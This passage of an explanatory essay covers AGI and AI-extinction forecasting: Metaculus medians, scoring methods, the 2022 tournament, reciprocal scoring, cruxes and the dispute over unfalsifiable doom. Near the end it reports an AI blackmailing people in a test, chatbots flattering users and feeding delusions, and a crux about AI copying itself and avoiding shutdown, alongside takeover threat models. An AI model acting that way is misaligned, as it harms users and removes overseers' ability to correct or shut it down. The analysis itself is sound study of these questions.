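Under OpenAI's charter, performance on paid work would be better evidence. OpenAI measures this with GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, but Tech Trenches found no GDPval score in Astra's launch announcement or safety document. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly, and even a high score wouldn't have proved much, because GDPval tests single tasks rather than whole jobs held for months.

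Whether Astra counts as AGI would depend on the forecasting question. The ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath scores do not count towards Metaculus's question on weakly general AI, so that question might stay open even if everyone agreed with Brockman. Metaculus's harder question would also require a robot that can build the model car. The tournament's question could resolve quickly if Bostrom said that Astra was AGI, even if others disagreed. The institute's panel would have much stronger grounds to vote no, because its definition requires an AI to outperform professionals on 90% of tasks, and OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours that autumn.

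Polymarket had a contract on whether OpenAI would announce before 2027 that it had achieved AGI, which left the judgment to the developer. The price implied a 12% chance in early June, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. In September, OpenAI's president gave his personal opinion at a briefing, and it was unclear to people who had bought "yes" whether this counted as an announcement by the company. The headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) suggests that people were still betting on the contract four days later.

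Holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote to settle disputes over this contract. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes how the same system handled a bet on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. The BBC and other outlets called his outfit a suit, and the market first settled as yes, but the token holders disputed this and changed it to no. a16z crypto argues that when traders distrust the settlement process, prices mix the chance of the event with guesses about how the judges will rule. A price for AGI is likely to have the same problem, because people can also disagree about what counts as AGI.

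A developer also has money at stake. Until April 2026, OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft were due to end if OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI, so a declaration could have saved it a lot of money. The companies then agreed that the payments would continue until 2030 regardless of technical progress. When Brockman spoke in September, no contract depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". That removed one reason to distrust him, but it also meant the claim had no contractual consequences. OpenAI still benefits if customers and investors believe it.

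### How the Metaculus medians moved

The table gives Metaculus's median dates for both questions. The 2022 figures come from Hadshar and the institute. The later figures come from copies of the question pages and from the site's list of questions in July 2026.

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
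| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The median forecast for weakly general AI was once as early as 18 October 2025, but by July 2026 it had returned to 2028, where it was before ChatGPT came out. The median for the harder question had moved eight years earlier since 2022, though it changed by only a few months in the last year of the table.

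The median forecast for weakly general AI should usually move later as long as the AI hasn't arrived, so a later median doesn't by itself show that forecasters were wrong. Suppose someone thinks that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any year, provided it hasn't arrived already. Her median is always about three years away, so each January she moves it a year later, although she hasn't changed her mind.

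Her probability for a fixed date behaves differently. She starts by giving AGI a 67% chance within five years. If the first year is empty, this falls to 59%, and if AGI arrives, it goes to 100%. Her average expectation for next year is

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 59% = 67%

so she can't expect to be more or less confident a year from now. What would suggest an error is a forecast that moves much further than the old one implied.

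On 31 August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. By late July 2026, a little over a third of that probability lay in the past. Rescaling the remaining probability to 100% puts the new median between late 2028 and mid-2029, depending on how the curve is drawn between those three points. The actual median was 23 August 2028. It had moved 16 months later in 11 months, slightly less than the passage of time alone would explain, so forecasters had, if anything, become a little more optimistic about how soon the question would resolve.

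But the question gained more than a hundred forecasters during that period. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns that an aggregate forecast can move because different people are forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind, so it follows named individuals such as Kokotajlo and Lifland.

Time changes the forecast for the harder question less. In October 2025 its lower quartile was three years away, so a year without AGI removed little of its probability, and a modest amount of good news about AI was enough to move the median earlier.

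### Scoring a date before it comes

A forecast that spreads its probability over many dates can be scored before AGI arrives. If a year ends without AGI, the score depends on the probability the forecast assigned to AGI not arriving by then.

If one person gave a 30% chance to AGI by the end of 2026 and another gave 5%, a year without it favours the second by

log₂ (0.95 ÷ 0.70) = 0.44 bits

which moves even odds between them to 58 to 42. If AGI does arrive, the first person gains log₂ (0.30 ÷ 0.05), or 2.6 bits, and the odds become 86 to 14 in her favour.

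Evidence from years without AGI builds up slowly because both forecasters thought such years were likely. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2026, even someone who had called it impossible that year would score only 0.51 bits better than the person who said 30%. If the two forecasters repeated their 30% and 5% every January, it would take ten years without AGI to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the one who said 5%. If they said 10% and 5%, it would take more than fifty.

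Forecasters can't escape these penalties by revising their dates. Someone who says in 2026 that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving that year, and says the same in 2027 about that year, has given a probability of 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, to AGI arriving in neither year. If it arrives in neither, her two yearly scores add up to the score for a single 49% forecast of that outcome.

A year without AGI can only count against the probability that forecasters gave it, so it never supports an early date. Suppose AGI arrives in 2029. At the end of 2028, the 30% forecaster is 1.3 bits behind, and you can't tell from the score that she is about to be proved right. A year later she is 1.3 bits ahead. Sceptics will always appear to be ahead until AGI arrives, which matters when they cite their record.

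When years pass without AGI, the forecaster who put less probability on its arriving in those years gains on the other, even if her median is earlier. For example, one forecaster might give AGI a 2% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 60% chance of arriving between 2028 and 2030. Another might have a median of 2045 but be so uncertain that he gives a 10% chance before 2028. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2028, the first forecaster gains 0.12 bits on the second, even though she expects AGI much sooner.

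The score for a forecast of "not yet" can also change later. Under the early Metaculus rules, the question resolves to the date on which the system's abilities first became public, even if people only later judge that it met the conditions. If somebody showed in 2028 that Astra as released could meet all four conditions, the arrival date for weakly general AI would be September 2026, and forecasters would lose the points they had earned for predicting that it would not arrive in the following two years.

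The choice of who judges whether AGI has arrived can affect forecasters' scores more than years of evidence. If Astra counts, the person who gave AGI a 30% chance by the end of 2026 scores 2.6 bits higher than the person who gave it 5%. If Astra doesn't count and nothing else arrives in time, the first person scores 0.44 bits lower. The two results differ by 3 bits, about as much evidence as seven years without AGI would provide, and that difference depends entirely on what the two people meant by AGI.

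## Forecasts of human extinction by 2100

If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to settle the forecast. The 2022 tournament still asked about extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median forecasts in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers' comments below it, and Astral Codex Ten.

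| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The experts gave extinction from AI about eight times the probability that the superforecasters did, and extinction from nuclear war about seven times. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. So part of the gap on AI may come from how readily people expect disasters of any kind.

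Such small estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. A member of the institute's staff wrote that this had surprised the team. He thought the format affected the tournament's participants less, but he had no test to show this.

The superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%. If humanity survives to 2100, the superforecasters' forecast will score only 0.04 bits better, which would move someone who started with even odds between the two forecasts to about 51 to 49 in the superforecasters' favor. The experts' forecast would be 3 bits better if AI caused extinction, but no one would be alive to score it.

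Paying for accuracy would make extinction forecasts worse. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 3% and will receive a payment in 2100 based on her Brier score. She can collect it only if humanity survives, so she maximizes her payment by forecasting 0%. The Brier score rewards her for reporting what she believes only if she gets paid whatever happens. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the tournament's prize money was therefore for other things, such as persuasive arguments, forecasts of smaller disasters and guesses about what other participants would say.

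### Why debate didn't bring the groups together

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active ones. When the institute followed up with some of them in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most still held the same views.

Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers spread the debate over 59 questions. He did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and found that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was hype. Others wrote that they had waited more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

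The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about extinction. The experts' 3% forecast is therefore a poor guide to what experts in general believe.

Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a later survey, the superforecasters' median forecast rose only from 0.38% to 1% when they had to assume that AGI would exist by 2070.

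The blogger Scott Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. After reading the results he lowered it to between 20% and 25%, still far above either group's median. He noted that the participants had also refused to defer to each other.

### Judging by the short-run record

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, so readers might trust the people who have forecast best so far. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their views on long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

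With 169 people, a correlation would usually fall within about 0.15 of zero by chance if there were no real link. A strong link would therefore probably have shown up, but a moderate one could have been hidden by luck in the accuracy scores. As a rough rule,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in accuracy that reflects skill)

If skill explained only a quarter of the variation in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. The quarter is hypothetical, but with only 38 questions, luck could explain much of the variation.

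The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology. These differences may also have cancelled out in the overall score, hiding any link between concern about AI and accuracy about AI. Testing for the link on the AI questions alone would avoid this, but there are too few of them to show much.

A bigger problem is that the two sides made similar near-term forecasts. The participants most and least worried about AI showed "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the tournament's report quoted below the Forecasting Research Institute announcement. They expected nearly the same benchmark scores by 2030. As in AI Digest's survey, near-term results can do little to show who is right when people expected the same results.

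The near-zero correlations weaken the common argument that the superforecasters' 0.38% deserves more trust because they have better records. Within the tournament, the more accurate forecasters were about as divided on extinction as the less accurate ones. People therefore have to choose between 0.38% and 3% on other grounds, though this doesn't make the two estimates equally plausible.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

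Reciprocal scoring compares a forecast with other people's forecasts when the outcome is not yet known. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Forecasters can get their scores within a day, even on a question about 2100.

The method is meant to reward honesty. A forecaster knows that the other team's members are skilled and assumes that they are trying to find the right answer. She can't see their forecasts, so her best guess at their conclusion is the one she reaches herself after careful work. If they reason the same way about her team, everyone does best by reporting what they believe. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes accuracy as the natural choice for people who have to coordinate without communicating.

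But forecasters can also converge on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, they have to do it too. This also assumes that careful people will reach the same answer, and they did not on extinction.

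The paper's mathematical model makes the difficulty easier to see. A forecaster who reports f, when the truth is θ and the others' average is m, gets

payoff = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − cost of her effort

Here α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize. Her best report is

f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of m) ÷ (α + π)

The model assumes that everyone's information is unbiased, so her two estimates are equal and she reports her real belief. Suppose instead that she believes the risk of extinction from AI is 3% and expects the others to say 0.4%. If the prize matters to her three times as much as the truth, she will report

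(3% + 3 × 0.4%) ÷ 4 = 1.05%

If only the prize matters, she will report 0.4%.

Karger and colleagues answer that people with strong track records are well calibrated, so a forecaster has little reason to expect the other team to be biased. But those records come from short-run questions, and it is unclear whether the same skill carries over to forecasting extinction.

They tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve within a month, on topics such as Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and added 17 superforecasters. The first group competed for prizes based on accuracy, the second competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and the third received prizes at random. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, where more negative is better.

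| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error of whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For best guesses, reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring (p = 0.40) and better than random prizes (p = 0.001). Ordinary scoring did somewhat better across the five percentiles forecast for each quantity (p = 0.03), but that result is hard to interpret because the measure isn't proper. It adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome, so a forecaster would do best by giving the same number for all five, however uncertain she was.

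The experiment is good evidence that people will work about as hard for a reciprocal prize as for an ordinary one. It is weaker evidence about extinction forecasts, because the superforecasters in the study were themselves competing to predict the real outcomes, so anyone predicting their forecasts was indirectly predicting those outcomes too. If two teams forecast extinction and are scored only on how well they predict each other, the scoring doesn't reward either team for being right about extinction.

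A second study came closer to this situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 Covid-19 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Later research supported some of their rankings, such as ranking contact tracing low, but mostly found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked as the best single policy.

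The teams using this method agreed closely about policies but badly underestimated the total number of deaths. Their combined median was 280,000 for 2020, when about 379,000 people died, and 110,000 for 2021, when about 317,000 had died by the end of September. The study had no comparison group, so teams scored in the ordinary way might have done no better.

Forecasters may also hold back what they know. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their real beliefs, though the average difference was only about 15%. A forecaster who wants the prize should ignore anything she knows that the other team doesn't. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding the same information, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But whoever finds it also has to persuade enough teammates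 to move the median.

In the 2022 tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates for every extinction risk. This would favour the sceptics if people who predict opinions well also tend to predict extinction well. But people with typical views may simply find it easier to guess what others think. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such measures a "silver standard" and recommend caution until they have proved useful, for example by predicting real outcomes.

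### Cruxes that settle by 2030

Instead of scoring the forecast for 2100, people can look for a crux, a nearer question whose answer would change their minds about it. Any forecast that depends on a crux has to obey a rule of arithmetic. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance. She would say 30% if the answer to the crux were yes and 15% if it were no, and she gives yes a one-in-three chance. Then

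⅓ × 30% + ⅔ × 15% = 20%

As with the yearly forecasts of AGI, the forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by their probability, so bad news can raise her estimate only if its absence would lower it.

A sceptic might put the risk at 0.12%. He sees a one-in-20 chance that the answer is yes, which would raise his estimate about eightfold, to 1%. To be consistent, he must lower it to about 0.07% if the answer is no. A yes would widen the gap between him and the first forecaster from 20 percentage points to 29, while a no would narrow it to 15. He thinks the answer will be no and, averaging over both answers, expects the gap to shrink by about four points. She expects it to shrink by only a quarter of a point.

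*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute looked for cruxes between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were experts whom the institute found through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

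They forecast "existential catastrophe", which included extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A collapse counted only if the world's population stayed below a million, or its economy below $1tn a year, for at least a million years. If a collapse began in 2099, nobody could confirm that it counted until at least a million years later.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so a lack of understanding doesn't seem to have kept them from agreeing.

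One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously. The concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if several more years of progress passed without such a demonstration. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 5% for the median pair of participants, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

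That figure understates how much a crux could matter to the sceptics, because a tenfold increase in their forecast, from 0.1% to 1%, closes less than one percentage point of the gap. The institute also gives examples of questions that are about as informative as the best ones many participants found.

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 20% | 20% |
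| Estimate after a yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate after a no | 29.7% | 0.41% |

In this example, a yes would lower the concerned participant's forecast and raise the sceptic's. Four unrelated yes answers as strong as the sceptic's would raise a forecast from 0.12% to about 15%. Three as strong as the concerned participant's would lower one from 20% to about 0.2%. But each person thinks a yes is unlikely, and the answers to real cruxes are related. The institute didn't ask how closely they are related, so nobody knows how far several answers together would move either side.

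The two groups also found different questions informative. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about research into making AI do what people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. The usual topics of public debate, including AI's near-term economic effects and most kinds of progress in its abilities, were weak cruxes. One question that mattered to both groups was whether their peers would change their minds.

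Questions about what would happen by 2030 could do little to change minds, because much of the disagreement was about later centuries. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. But the concerned participants' median date for AI displacing humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, close to the concerned group's 40%.

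The gap may also matter less for policy than it seems. Several sceptics thought even a 1% risk was high. One wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of most people dying as to a 25% chance.

### Whether claims of doom are unfalsifiable

A crux can exist only if a belief in doom implies predictions about the years before it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the best-known pessimists make no such predictions. They write for Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute.

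Barnett and colleagues criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI trained by anything like today's methods will end up with goals very different from ours, and that once it is powerful enough it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues say that a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should also make predictions about existing AI systems, and that without such predictions the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence before they believe the argument.

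Barnett and colleagues add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence because companies train their models to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could explain away anyone's kindness in the same way. They argue that a co-worker who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

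Yudkowsky and Soares give six specific examples as evidence in the book's online appendix, including Anthropic's Claude resorting to blackmail in a test, Grok calling itself MechaHitler, and chatbots encouraging users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all ways that humans also behave badly, so the examples count against the claim that AI has alien goals.

Both sides have trouble being consistent. If MechaHitler is evidence against the theory, then the theory has implications for present AI and is falsifiable. Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that the theory fails the test on its natural reading, and that its defenders then switch to a reading that can't be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares can't count blackmail and flattery as support for their theory while dismissing good behaviour entirely. If such incidents make the theory more likely, their absence must make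 it less likely, though Yudkowsky and Soares can say that the absence is weaker evidence.

The forum user S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, responds to the essay almost paragraph by paragraph. S.K. points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed an obsession with spirals, which hardly seems human. S.K. also argues that human-like goals would not be very reassuring, given the harm people have done to each other.

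S.K.'s best reply is that no present AI could survive without people or take over the world, so an AI with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. Both theories therefore predict roughly the good behaviour seen now. This defence is reasonable, but it concedes much of the charge, because it means the decisive test comes only once AI is strong enough to take over. S.K. does not really answer the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares fail to make clear predictions in advance, and says instead that nobody knows of a goal that would be safe to give an AI.

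Pessimists also argue that an outcome can be easier to foresee than the path to it. A beginner playing chess against a strong program can be almost sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. But that confidence rests on the many games such programs have won against beginners, and no one has observed a superintelligence. Forecasts of a distant outcome also usually imply something about the years before it. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth in 2100 can say where to look for it next year.

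A forecast can be tested against one rival view but not against another. Decades ago, some people warned about powerful, general AI, while others thought AI would always be a set of narrow tools. Events since then have favoured the warnings. But those events have not tested the warnings against the view that the same AI would arrive and we would live happily with it.

The dispute over whether people will get more than one try at making powerful AI safe is easier to test. Yudkowsky and Soares say that safety methods must work the first time an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, because there will be no chance to learn from failure. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI can resist control in some situations but not in others, which would let people find and fix problems, as they did with cars and planes. They note that language models became far more obedient between GPT-1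 and GPT-5. The two sides could forecast whether faults that developers fix in one model will return in the next in forms that are harder to detect, and the results could be known within a few years.

### Confident denials

The book's claim is falsifiable by Popper's strict standard. If someone built a superintelligence and people were still alive years later, they could see that the claim was false. Only extinction could refute the claim that AI certainly won't kill everyone, and nobody would be left to observe it. As with forecasts of AGI, sceptics will appear to be right every year until the event happens.

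A forecaster who is highly confident of extinction also risks a larger scoring penalty than one who gives a moderate estimate. If humanity survives to 2100, a sceptic who gave extinction a 0.12% chance will outscore someone who gave it 20% by only 0.3 bits, and someone who gave it 95% by 4.3 bits. Neither difference will be known in time to inform decisions made now.

A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but great confidence in it is hard to justify. This applies equally to a forecast of a 95% chance of extinction and to one of a one-in-a-thousand chance. To defend the lower figure, a sceptic needs good reasons to think that AI will stay weak, that its goals will be harmless, or that people will catch its mistakes in time. Humanity has survived every earlier technology, which is some evidence of low risk, but forecasters could not have observed any other outcome.

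Barnett and colleagues don't meet their own standard much better than the book does. They say that AI's most plausible risks are those with precedents in existing systems and that developers can correct faults as they appear, but they don't say what finding would change their minds. When an AI blackmails people in a test, they classify the behaviour as human. A critic could fairly ask what AI behaviour they would count as evidence for the other side.

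S.K. objects that even a 20% chance of extinction would be far too high to accept. If so, showing that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident doesn't show that building superintelligence is safe. To show that, Barnett and colleagues would have to defend a low probability of their own, and they give none.

The sceptics in the 2023 project did better because they gave a probability, named findings that would raise it and estimated by how much. If METR or a similar group reports before 2030 that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, anyone can check whether the sceptics raise their probability by as much as they estimated.
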